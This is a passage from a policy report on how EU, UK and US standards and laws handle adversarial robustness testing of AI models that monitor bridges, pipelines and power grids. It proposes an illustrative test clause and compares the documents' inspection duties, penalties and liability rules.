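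The robustness draft is further behind. JTC 21 began it in May 2025 as prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", and its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian record of the project, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). By July, a data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), listed Part 2 as "Transparency". On 4 August JTC 21 started separate projects for accuracy and robustness. DIN lists these as Parts 4 and 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, with robustness numbered prEN 18229-5.

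The old number still causes confusion. In November 2026 DIN listed Part 2 under its former title but with a summary about transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers providers to Part 2 in its non-binding guide to robustness, but that reference now leads to the wrong standard.

If the new robustness part moves at the same pace as EN 18286, it would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the duties apply. prEN 18282 took 18 months from the start of the project to reach its enquiry, although the drafters of Part 5 can presumably reuse text from that earlier draft.

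The delay affects faults more than attacks, because the Act treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity matter. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) sets out to connect legal terms with machine-learning research. The division between faults and attacks is awkward for a bridge monitor. An accelerometer that reports the same value all day may have broken, or someone may have frozen its signal. The classifier makes the same mistake either way, but the supplier would consult a different standard for each cause.

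### What the public sample contains

DIN sells the full draft at prices from €149.80. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions, so it shows which subjects the standard covers but not the requirements.

Clause 10 of prEN 18282, formally titled *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The headings under each follow the verbs of Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft defines detecting as identifying an attack or an attempted one, and controlling as limiting, containing or managing its consequences over time. For example, on a bridge, an alarm from a learned anomaly detector would be a form of detection, and a rule that sends an inspector whenever the data fail a check would be a form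 of control, though the draft may require neither.

Clause 11, on testing, has headings for poisoning resistance (11.4), adversarial testing (11.5), red-team testing (11.8) and acceptance criteria (11.9). In red-team testing, people attack the system on behalf of its owner or supplier. Under adversarial testing, separate headings cover the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about what the attacker knows (11.5.4). A repeatable test needs all of these, so the drafters have at least addressed the right subjects. No heading mentions a perturbation budget or an adaptive attacker, though the text on test design could cover both.

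Clause 11 runs from page 36 to page 39. The acceptance criteria begin on page 39, as do two other testing clauses and clause 12, which leaves room for only a few sentences. These can hardly include pass marks for every kind of high-risk system, from bridge monitors to software that grades exams.

Some of the definitions affect what a supplier would have to test:

- An adversarial example contains a "small perturbation", with no figure for how small. A printed patch or a replayed recording may fall outside this definition. The definition of model evasion is broader and would include both, since it covers any attack that changes the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.
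- Data poisoning includes the poisoning of data used while the model is in service, as well as training data. An intruder who falsifies stored pressure readings might therefore count as poisoning the data, evading the model or both.
- Cybersecurity means resilience against "malicious third parties". As with Article 15, it is doubtful whether this covers a contractor with a valid password.

The draft's scope excludes conventional cybersecurity, which probably includes authentication of sensor messages. The draft may therefore leave to other standards one of the few defences that an inspector can test in a day.

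### Objective criteria and justified alternatives

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately achieves its goal. The introduction sets out four principles for interpreting the standard, and two of them limit what these criteria can do.

Under principle 4, the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It aims for proportionate, evidence-based measures in line with the state of the art. A standard can have objective criteria without offering such a guarantee. For example, laboratories can agree on whether a car passed a crash test, even though passing does not guarantee that nobody will die in the car.

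Principle 3 is harder to reconcile with them. Because techniques are not equally mature for every type of system, it allows a provider to use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider can justify the choice in its technical documentation. For example, the supplier of a vibration classifier might decide that adversarial training is unattainable because it has no recordings of damage on the bridge in question. It might then install range checks instead and explain why. An inspector could confirm that the explanation exists, but to reject it, the inspector would need to know whether simulated damage would have been good enough, and experts disagree about that. Meanwhile, the supplier could claim that it has followed the standard and so benefits from the presumption of conformity.

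The principle has a sensible purpose, because few defences for vibration models have been published and several have been tested only in laboratories. A standard that made one compulsory could force a supplier to install a defence that does not work on its structure, or to lose clean accuracy for no gain in safety. The drafters could keep the flexibility and still limit its abuse by requiring any alternative to pass the same test as the technique it replaces. How objective the criteria are will depend largely on whether clause 11.9 requires this.

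### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose a laboratory attacks a bridge monitor 300 times and every attack fails. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is 0.0099. The laboratory can therefore state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. After n attacks with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks.

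The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If 1% of a large pool of attacks always work and the other 99% never do, a laboratory that picks 300 at random has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of missing every attack that works. Its bound of 1% would be roughly right for an attack picked at random, but an adaptive attacker looks for one that works and then uses it every time, with a success rate of 100%. If the pool contains no attack designed against the defence being tested, even a million trials will not reveal the weakness.

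The trials also have to be independent. If the laboratory attacks ten recordings 30 times each, and the result depends mostly on the recording, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten failed attacks give an upper bound of 26%. A supplier can inflate the number of trials by cutting one lorry's crossing into hundreds of short samples.

The risk posed by a true success rate of 1% depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to cause a false closure needs to succeed only once. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%, and an attacker who can try every hour makes 300 attempts in under two weeks. The same rate is nearly useless for hiding a growing crack, because the attacker has to succeed day after day for months.

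When a test has a pass mark, a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model must correctly classify at least 90% of 300 attacked recordings. A model whose true robust accuracy is 88% will pass about one test in six by luck. If its supplier can repeat the test with fresh recordings and report only the successful attempt, the model has about an even chance of passing within four tries. A rule must therefore require the supplier to register each test beforehand and report every result.

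### The international standards

Two ISO/IEC projects deal with parts of this problem. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to measure robustness. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), gives background on existing methods. BSI (2022), the British standards body, issued Part 2 as a draft under the same title. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show, for example, that no change within a stated range alters the model's answer. Like the certified radius in randomised smoothing, such a proof covers adaptive attackers, but it is harder to obtain for larger networks.

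Part 3 covers statistical methods, which include the 300-trial calculation. In the draft that BSI released for comment in February 2026, ISO/IEC argues that these methods allow a wide exploration of a network's inputs and can reinforce any other assessment. This is a good reason to use them for noise and sensor faults, but they are weaker against a deliberate attacker, who does not pick inputs at random.

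ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems and helps a supplier decide which attacks to consider. ISO/IEC 24029 helps the supplier measure how the model performs. prEN 18282 adapts its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

Neither gives a presumption of conformity by itself. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, but the Commission would still have to cite it. prEN 18282 also has no normative references (other documents that a user of the standard must apply), so a supplier could follow it without using any method from ISO/IEC 24029.

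### An illustrative clause for a bridge monitor

A testable clause would need more detail than a general standard for all AI systems can give. No committee has proposed the example below, and engineers would have to adjust its numbers for each bridge. A monitor with 20 accelerometers reports once a day whether a road bridge is sound or damaged, and the owner wants to postpone inspections when the report is good. Sensor noise is about 0.002 m/s², and a heavy lorry causes peaks of about 0.2 m/s².

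The testers try to hide damage in three ways:

| Test | Sensors under the attacker's control | Permitted change | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 20 | Up to 0.005 m/s² per reading | Intruder in the data store who avoids notice |
| B | Five on one data logger | Any value within ±20 m/s² | Someone with access to one cabinet |
| C | All 20 | Replay of any earlier day | Intruder with a crude method |

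The rest of the clause reads as follows.

1. Knowledge: the supplier gives the testers the model, its training code, every screening rule and every alarm threshold.
2. Data: the testers use 300 days of recordings from the undamaged bridge, spread over all seasons, and 300 simulated days on which a main girder has lost 10% of its stiffness over five metres. The supplier has used none of these days in training.
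3. Effort: two testers with experience of adaptive attacks, independent of the supplier, work for 20 days. They design at least one attack against each defence in the system.
4. Pass mark: in each test, the system reports damage or tampering on at least 285 of the 300 damaged days. A day counts as missed if any attack hides the damage. Without an attack, the system raises an alarm on no more than three of the undamaged days.
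5. Retest: the testers repeat the full test every two years and after any change to the sensors, the thresholds or the design of the model. After routine retraining, they recompute their best attacks for the new model and apply the same pass mark.
6. Consequence: until the system passes, the owner may not postpone an inspection because of its reports.

The budget is in physical units because the physical change allowed by a budget on scaled data depends on the scaling. If a supplier divides all readings by 10 m/s², a budget of 0.003 allows changes of 0.03 m/s². If it divides them by 1 m/s², the same budget allows changes of 0.003 m/s². An inspector can compare a budget of 0.005 m/s² directly with the noise level on the sensor's data sheet.

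The pass mark covers the whole system, so the supplier may choose which defences to use. A classifier alone cannot pass test C, because a replayed healthy day is a genuine recording of a healthy bridge. The supplier would have to add a way to detect the replay, such as authenticated time stamps or a few separately wired strain gauges that the testers do not control. The limit on false alarms, three in 300 days, amounts to about four a year, which is few enough that an owner could investigate each one.

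Most current systems would probably fail, judging by the Carlini-Wagner result on the model bridge. An owner whose monitoring system fails could still use it as an additional warning, since the clause would only prevent the owner from inspecting less often than normal.

The weakest part is the simulated damage, because testers cannot make up for an unrealistic simulation with more effort. A backdoor could also survive the test, so the clause would need to be combined with checks on the supplier's training data. Two teams could still reach different results in 20 days. An authority could reduce this problem by keeping the attacks from every test and giving them to the next team as a starting point.

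### Rules for the process or numbers to meet

The clause above combines a process standard, which prescribes steps such as identifying relevant attacks, testing against them and recording the results, with a numerical standard, which sets a budget and a pass mark. Judging by its headings and principles, prEN 18282 is mostly a process standard.

Its drafters have a good argument for that choice. The project is due to take 26 months from start to publication, so any attack named at the start would already be two years old when suppliers first had to resist it. A numerical pass mark would also give suppliers a reason to build for the test. The image classifier with dummy classes would have met a pass mark of 55% until the DAWA attack appeared. A supplier that must consider the state of the art each year has to take such an attack into account even if no committee has revised the standard.

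There is also no single number that would make sense for all AI systems. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. In its request, the Commission recognised that providers need a range of technical options, but the planned standards were too general to offer them. The paper appeared six months before the draft of prEN 18282, but the draft gives little space to acceptance criteria, which suggests that the criticism still applies.

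The objection to process standards is that a supplier can complete every step while testing only against weak attacks, and still sell a model that is easy to fool. The presumption of conformity would then make the supplier's choice of attacks harder to challenge than it is under Article 15 alone. If a standard sets an attack budget and a pass mark, an inspector can repeat the test and compare the score with the pass mark.

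*Lost in Vagueness* proposes several layers of standards, which seems to suit infrastructure well. The harmonised standard would fix the procedure, including the testers' independence and access to the model. A shorter document for each type of asset would specify the sensors, budgets and pass marks, and engineers who know bridges or water mains could revise it more often. The main JTC 21 projects on the Luxembourg list include guidance on risk management for critical digital infrastructure, but no counterpart for bridges, pipes or railways. In the meantime, owners can put the numbers in their contracts, but a small road authority may lack both the expertise to choose them and the bargaining power to insist on them.

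## Guidance and security law in the United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom and the United States have no general law like the EU AI Act. Government agencies in both countries publish advice on attacks against AI, but owners do not have to follow it. The binding security rules in both countries mostly protect the computers and networks that a monitoring model runs on. A US pipeline rule is a rare exception, because it requires operators to test the leak-detection software itself.

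### Joint principles for AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and valves. Nine security agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance, led by the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart. It explicitly covers predictive maintenance.

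The agencies hold people responsible for physical safety, whatever software they use, and advise owners to keep a person involved in critical decisions. If a tool only makes recommendations, the owner can pass them through its usual procedure for approving changes. The agencies also advise that staff be able to check the tool's output against something else, such as another vibration or temperature sensor or their own senses. Against an attacker, this check is worth more than keeping a person involved, because an engineer who sees only the falsified signal will probably agree with the model, as the black-box attack on the Los Alamos frame suggested.

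CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which the owner stops using the AI system and returns to conventional automation or manual work. These thresholds suit a model that visibly deteriorates, but an attack that hides damage leaves the model's apparent performance unchanged, so it would not trigger the fallback until somebody inspected the asset.

Validation should start on test equipment, move to realistic systems outside production and only then continue in service. The agencies tell owners to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and to have testers attack the system regularly. They do not set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

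They illustrate the advice with a fictional owner who wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The example lists only one risk, that the owner might replace equipment too early. It sets no target for missed failures, although an attacker who hides a failing generator could cause far more harm than an unnecessary replacement. In a second example, software checks the AI's downtime predictions for outliers. This would catch an extreme forecast but miss a failing generator that an attacker has made to look ordinary, because its predicted downtime would not be an outlier.

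The agencies' advice on suppliers is more useful. They recommend that owners negotiate contracts requiring suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, report any sign that it can give improper advice, and let the owner switch it off. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. Such designs limit the damage an intruder in the AI system can do to the equipment, but they do not stop anyone from falsifying the data before it is sent.

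CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems. Their disclaimer describes every action under the guidance as voluntary.

### NIST's account of the limits

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST report cited earlier for its descriptions of poisoning and black-box attacks, is also a guide to defences. It sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can do and knows. A bridge owner could use these categories to write a test specification. Specifying "evasion, white-box, all sensors" would create a different contractual obligation from specifying "backdoor, control of the training data".

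The report discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion, and acknowledges that each has drawbacks. The first two reduce accuracy on clean data, and the third needs a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large models. The report also treats theoretical limits on robustness and the difficulty of evaluating defences as open problems. The results of adversarial training on the model bridge fit this account.

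Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use. This is reasonable for a report covering everything from chatbots to power plants, but it leaves inspectors without a pass mark. According to a footnote, NIST guidance of this kind creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. A supplier therefore cannot expect to escape liability just by showing that it followed the report.

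### The British code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but the government planned from the start to turn it into an international standard. The European standards body ETSI first issued a technical specification based on the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the specification has 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, covering an AI system from design to retirement. In December 2025 ETSI published the full European standard, EN 304 223, as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). The industry group techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the government would update the code to match.

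Both the code and the standard distinguish requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". Under the code, developers must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and test a model's security before releasing it. The organisation that operates the system must test it again before use. The code recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills. These duties are better than those many owners now write into contracts, because they assign tasks to particular parties. An auditor can check that a test took place, but a supplier can meet the testing requirement with a fixed attack, because the code lets the parties decide how strong the test must be and what result is acceptable.

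EN 304 223 is easy to confuse with the draft prEN 18282 because both are European cybersecurity standards for AI, but JTC 21 is writing prEN 18282 to support the AI Act. The Commission has not cited EN 304 223 as a harmonised standard under that Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. No statute in Britain makes EN 304 223 compulsory.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 already impose security duties on many operators in energy, transport, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament* explains that operators must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to manage risks to their network and information systems. This wording is about as open to interpretation as Article 15's. An authority could decide that an untested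 pressure model is an unmanaged risk, but the regulations do not mention models.

Size thresholds exempt many owners from the regulations, such as a county council with hundreds of old bridges. A water supplier is covered if it serves at least 200,000 people, and a road authority only if its roads carry more than 50 billion vehicle miles a year.

Twelve regulators enforce the regime. Many of them assess operators with the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of security outcomes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre expanded the framework's coverage of AI risks in 2025. The framework is guidance, but it has more practical force than the AI code because an operator that ignores it risks an adverse finding from a regulator with legal powers.

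The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these regulations. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was not yet law at that point. The compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects the main duties to take effect only around 2028, because they depend on further regulations.

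Three changes matter for a monitoring system:

- **Suppliers.** Regulators could designate a company as a critical supplier if an incident that disrupts its service would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life, as Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* describes. A firm that monitors pipes for several large water companies might qualify. A small specialist with sensors on six bridges almost certainly would not.
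- **Reporting.** Operators would have to notify regulators within 24 hours and report fully within 72 hours. The duty would extend to incidents capable of causing harm. At present, an operator must report an incident that significantly affects the continuity of its service, and falsified corrosion data may interrupt nothing for years.
- **Penalties.** Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) describes tougher fines based on turnover. As introduced, the Bill set a maximum of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, whichever is higher. The present maximum is £17 million. For a water company with a turnover of £2 billion, it would rise to £80 million.

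The Bill as introduced had no provision on AI. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen, with detailed regulations to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as a very broad power to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, argues in *Cyber security* that it is too narrow. He describes it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, which is software that chooses and carries out its own actions. When an MP asked for an example of what the amendment would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

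As Miller reads it, the clause hardly applies to asset management. A classifier that labels a cracked bridge as sound has processed false data in the ordinary way. It has not escaped anyone's control, and no agent was involved. As Smith reads it, the government might be able to test such a classifier, but neither account mentions a duty on the supplier to make it robust. Miller also objects that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. The lack of a duty to report them would affect bridges too, although the wider reporting duty might cover some falsified data that an operator discovers in time. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that in October the government had promised to examine how organisations could report near misses.

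### American rules for power grids

Owners of the main American power grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and makes them binding. They apply to the bulk system, broadly the network at 100 kilovolts and above, but not to most local distribution lines.

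Whether the NERC CIP standards cover a computer depends largely on how quickly its failure or misuse would cause harm. It counts as a cyber asset of the bulk electric system if the effect would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. State-estimation software in a control centre will usually meet this test, because operators act on its results at once. A model that forecasts transformer failures from the gases dissolved in their oil usually will not, because if an attacker hides a rise in those gases, the transformer may fail weeks later. The 15-minute limit makes sense for rules about keeping the grid running, but it excludes most of asset management, where harm builds up slowly.

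The forecasting model can still come under many of the rules because of where it runs. If the owner runs it inside the protected network of a more important system, it needs access controls, security updates and a record of approved configurations. These measures would make it harder for an intruder to replace the model, but not for someone to feed it false readings from outside the protected network. None of the standards requires an owner to measure how many false readings it takes to make the model's forecasts wrong.

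Regional bodies do, however, audit the owners against these standards, and the law allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for one group of utilities after finding 127 violations. Existing auditors would therefore enforce any robustness test added to the standards, though their experience is in conventional network security.

### American rules for pipelines

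After a ransomware attack led to the shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) imposed security directives on the most important pipeline operators. It has since renewed them, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule. The directives require operators to identify their critical cyber systems, separate their networks, control access and monitor for intrusions. Operators must also assess whether those measures work, on a schedule that TSA reviews.

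The TSA's definition is wider than NERC's. A system or its data can count as critical if a compromise could disrupt operations, with no 15-minute limit. Software that decides when a corroded section needs repair might qualify, since an operator misled by it could lose the use of the pipeline. The directives also mention red-team testing as one way to assess security. An operator could choose to include the model in such a test, but a test that attacked only the network would also comply.

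Federal pipeline safety law goes further, because it covers the leak-detection model as well as its network. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration requires operators that use computer-based leak detection on oil and other hazardous-liquid pipelines to follow API RP 1130, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute, when they operate, maintain and test the software. A tester can draw liquid from the line to see whether the software detects the loss, or change the software's inputs to imitate a leak. The rule was in place long before the current debate about AI.

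The recommended practice lets the operator set much of the required performance, and the test covers accidental leaks. But the test could be made adversarial with little new equipment. While one tester draws liquid from the line, a second could replay last week's pressure readings to the software. The inspector would record how much liquid left the line before anyone noticed. If the detector is a learned model, a stronger version would let the second tester study the model and design false readings to defeat it.

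Road bridges appear to have no comparable American cybersecurity rule. Federal law deals with their condition mainly through compulsory inspection.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is one of the few American laws on AI that controls infrastructure. The Act mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing, but one section requires the deployer of a critical AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk-management policy. The deployer must consider NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework.

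"Controls" is the important word for asset management. A model that closes a valve when it detects a burst plainly controls part of a water network. A model that only advises an engineer to inspect a bridge probably does not control the bridge, even if the engineer nearly always agrees. A court could decide either way about a tool whose maintenance ranking goes into the work schedule without review.

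Even where the duty applies, the Act requires only a policy, which the deployer may write after putting the system into service. Its contents might range from a commitment to test against adaptive attackers to a single paragraph about passwords. The section names no inspectorate and sets no penalty of its own, so its main effect may be in court, where a claimant could cite a missing or inadequate policy after an accident.

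### The four-part test

The table shows whether each document would require a condition-monitoring model to be robust. "Model test" means a repeatable test of the model's resistance to attack, with a pass mark.

| Document | Duty-holder | Model test | Body that checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA principles | None; advice to owners | None | None | None |
| NIST taxonomy | None | None | None | None |
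| UK code and EN 304 223 | Developer and operator, if they adopt it | Testing required, no pass mark | None by law | None by law |
| UK NIS Regulations and Bill | Larger operators; designated suppliers under the Bill | None | Sector regulator | Fines, up to 4% of turnover under the Bill as introduced |
| NERC standards | Owners and operators of the bulk grid | None | Regional auditors, NERC and the federal regulator | Over $1 million per violation per day |
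| TSA directives | Selected pipeline operators | Security assessment, no pass mark for models | TSA | Civil penalties |
| Leak-detection rule | Operators of hazardous-liquid pipelines | Test for leaks, not attacks | Federal or state pipeline inspectors | Civil penalties |
| Montana's Act | Deployer of AI that controls a facility | None | None named | None specified |

The leak-detection rule comes closest, although it was not written with attackers in mind. It shows that a regulator can require a physical test of a detection model while letting the operator choose the model. The documents that discuss adversarial examples in most detail cannot be enforced.

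### Contracts, insurance and negligence

API RP 1130 became legally binding because a federal agency wrote it into a regulation. Guidance can also become binding without new law, most directly through a contract.

NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for sensitive government information on contractors' computers. It does not legally bind private companies by itself, but the US Department of Defense requires its contractors to follow it and report a score of up to 110 for how fully they do so. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in 2021. An outside consultant told it in 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct its report until 2023. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

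The example does not involve adversarial attacks on AI, and there seems to be no comparable case about a monitoring model. But a road agency could copy the arrangement by writing a robustness test into its contract and requiring the supplier to report its score truthfully. A supplier that reported the result of a weak test as the result of a strong one would then risk more than losing the next contract. The agency would still need someone who could tell which test had been run. In the defence case, the contractor learned its true score from an outside assessment, which supports paying for one.

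Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* predicts that British companies outside the Bill's scope will still face new demands from customers, suppliers and insurers. For example, a water company might require a small sensor firm to meet its security terms even if no regulator designates the firm.

Insurers enforce conditions by asking about them before they sell a policy. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers discovered that the manufacturer had protected only part of its systems this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

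An insurer could likewise ask whether an independent team has attacked a bridge monitor, and on what terms. Insurers learned to value multi-factor authentication from many claims in which it was missing, but no attack on an asset-management model has been documented, so they have no losses from which to calculate a discount for robustness. They are more likely to exclude the risk or ignore it than to pay for a careful test.

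Negligence law can require a sensible precaution even when an entire industry has ignored it. The *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 concerned two barges that sank in a storm off the American coast. Their tugs had no working radios, so the crews missed the weather warnings. The court held the tug owners liable, even though few owners supplied radios at the time. After a bridge collapse, a claimant could similarly argue that the owner should have tested its classifier against adaptive attackers, and could cite the CISA principles and the NIST taxonomy as evidence that the danger was well known.

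The owner would have two good replies. First, radios were cheap and worked, whereas a defended classifier may still fail against a skilled attacker. Second, the claimant would have to show that a reasonable test would have prevented the collapse, which is difficult if the attacker used a method that competent testers might have missed. The claim would be much stronger if the owner had cut physical inspections because it relied on the model, since continuing them was an obvious and effective precaution.

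Some legislatures have made following guidance a legal defence. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain claims over breaches of personal data if they follow a recognised security framework, including several from NIST. A similar law for infrastructure AI would encourage owners to adopt a standard without requiring them to. But if the chosen framework had no demanding robustness test, the law would also protect owners whose models remain easy to fool.

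### Sector regulators or a general AI rule

One argument for sector regulators is that the importance of a change in sensor readings, measured in physical units, depends on the asset. A change of 0.005 m/s² may be invisible on a bridge with heavy traffic and obvious on a quiet one. A pressure error that matters in a small water zone may be harmless in a trunk main. An inspector of bridges or pipes knows these differences, already has the right to visit the asset, and can judge the model together with its safeguards. A weak classifier is less dangerous, for example, if a crew walks the line every month whatever the model's output. NIST's refusal to recommend one level of acceptable risk supports this view, as does the difficulty of fitting a damage classifier into the categories of the EU AI Act.

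The usual objection to sector rules is that they leave gaps. The British regulations do not cover the council's bridges, and the 15-minute test excludes the transformer model. A general rule could cover both, and it would give a supplier that sells the same anomaly detector to railways and water companies one set of duties. Sector regulators may also lack the legal power to act. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their routine surveys of public water systems. Several states and water associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

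The EU's experience weakens this reply, because a general law can have gaps too. The AI Act places almost no direct duty on a track-inspection camera, and the EU postponed the Act's duties because it lacked technical detail that sector engineers would have to supply. The layered approach that *Lost in Vagueness* proposes for standards could also work for laws. A general rule would set the test procedure, and sector regulators would set the pass marks and penalties.

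Expertise is the strongest reason to share at least part of the work. Under the illustrative bridge clause, two testers work for 20 days on each system, so a pair working 200 days a year could complete ten tests. If each of Britain's twelve regulators hired its own pair, some pairs would have too few systems to test and others would have a backlog. A shared team of the same 24 people could do up to 120 tests a year wherever they were needed, and could try an attack that worked on a water detector against a similar detector on a railway.

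## Compulsory physical inspection of bridges

Federal law requires in-person inspection of American road bridges, normally every two years, although bridges have no equivalent of the pipeline leak test. These inspections limit how long damage can go unnoticed if an adversarial attack causes a monitoring model to miss it, and they do so even if nobody has measured the model's robustness.

### Who inspects, and how closely

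The rules for bridge inspection are the National Bridge Inspection Standards, part 650 of title 23 of the federal regulations. Congress ordered the standards in 1968, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) revised them in 2022. They now apply to bridges longer than 20 feet on all public roads, but not to railway bridges. According to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023), each state is responsible for nearly all the public road bridges within its borders, including city and county bridges.

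A qualified team leader must be at the bridge and take an active part throughout every routine inspection, according to the current text of *Inspection procedures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Team leaders must complete an approved course and score at least 70% on its final test. Each state keeps a registry of its inspectors, with their qualifications and any action taken against them.

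Nonredundant steel tension members require the closest inspection. These are steel parts under tension whose fracture could bring down the bridge because no other part could take over the load. The inspector must come within arm's length of the entire member, including any accessible interior of a hollow beam, to find fatigue cracks while they are small. The procedures contain no exemption for sections that appear sound from sensor readings.

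The owner must immediately close any bridge found to meet the state's closure criteria or to be unable to carry three tons. On the main national routes, the state must tell FHWA within 24 hours about a full or partial closure, or about a critical steel member in serious condition.

### What the rules allow for drones, sensors and AI

The regulation lets inspectors use advanced technologies as equipment. FHWA adds that these may "supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their visual and physical methods. A drone, for instance, cannot hammer on a beam to listen for defects, and if its photographs show a worrying change, an inspector has to check it by touch. Under water, sonar may replace a diver for the general survey but not for the closer examination.

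That advice comes from a guidance document without the force of law. The regulation itself gives firmer protection by requiring a team leader at the bridge. A state could not meet that requirement by having an engineer review a model's output in an office, but it could still use AI to sort photographs or identify where the team should look first.

The one exception concerns scour, the erosion of a riverbed around a bridge's foundations. A state must have a plan of action for every bridge that scour could endanger, and for certain low-risk bridges the plan may consist of monitoring alone. If such a plan depends on sensors, someone who falsifies their readings removes the main safeguard between inspections. A flood can undermine a pier in hours, so the next scheduled inspection could come too late.

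The inspection procedures in force on 10 July 2026 were last amended in September 2022. The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill to renew federal transport funding, may change them. According to ASCE, a House committee had approved the bill by 62 votes to 2, but it was not yet law in June 2026. In a letter, Pelaez (2026) praised the bill for its "updated bridge inspection standards" but did not explain what the update is. His company, Cyvl, sells AI for surveying roads and bridges and stands to gain from the bill.

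A new federal rule on monitoring models would also face a procedural obstacle. Since May 2026, the transport department has had to identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant regulation it issues, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

### How long a deceived monitor can hide damage

The ordinary interval between routine inspections is 24 months. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022), the notice that introduced the revised rules, allows states to extend it to 48 months for bridges that meet set criteria, and up to 72 months after a more rigorous risk assessment. Inspections may be up to two months late if the interval is shorter than 24 months, and up to three months late otherwise.

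Suppose an attacker starts falsifying a monitor's data the day after an inspection, just as a crack begins to grow. If inspectors find the crack on their next visit, it has been hidden for one full inspection interval. The last column below assumes the crack doubles in length every year.

| Interval (months) | Longest concealment | With permitted delay | Average, if damage starts at a random time | Growth of the crack over one interval |
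|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 14 | 6 | 2 times |
| 24 | 24 | 27 | 12 | 4 times |
| 48 | 48 | 51 | 24 | 16 times |
| 72 | 72 | 75 | 36 | 64 times |

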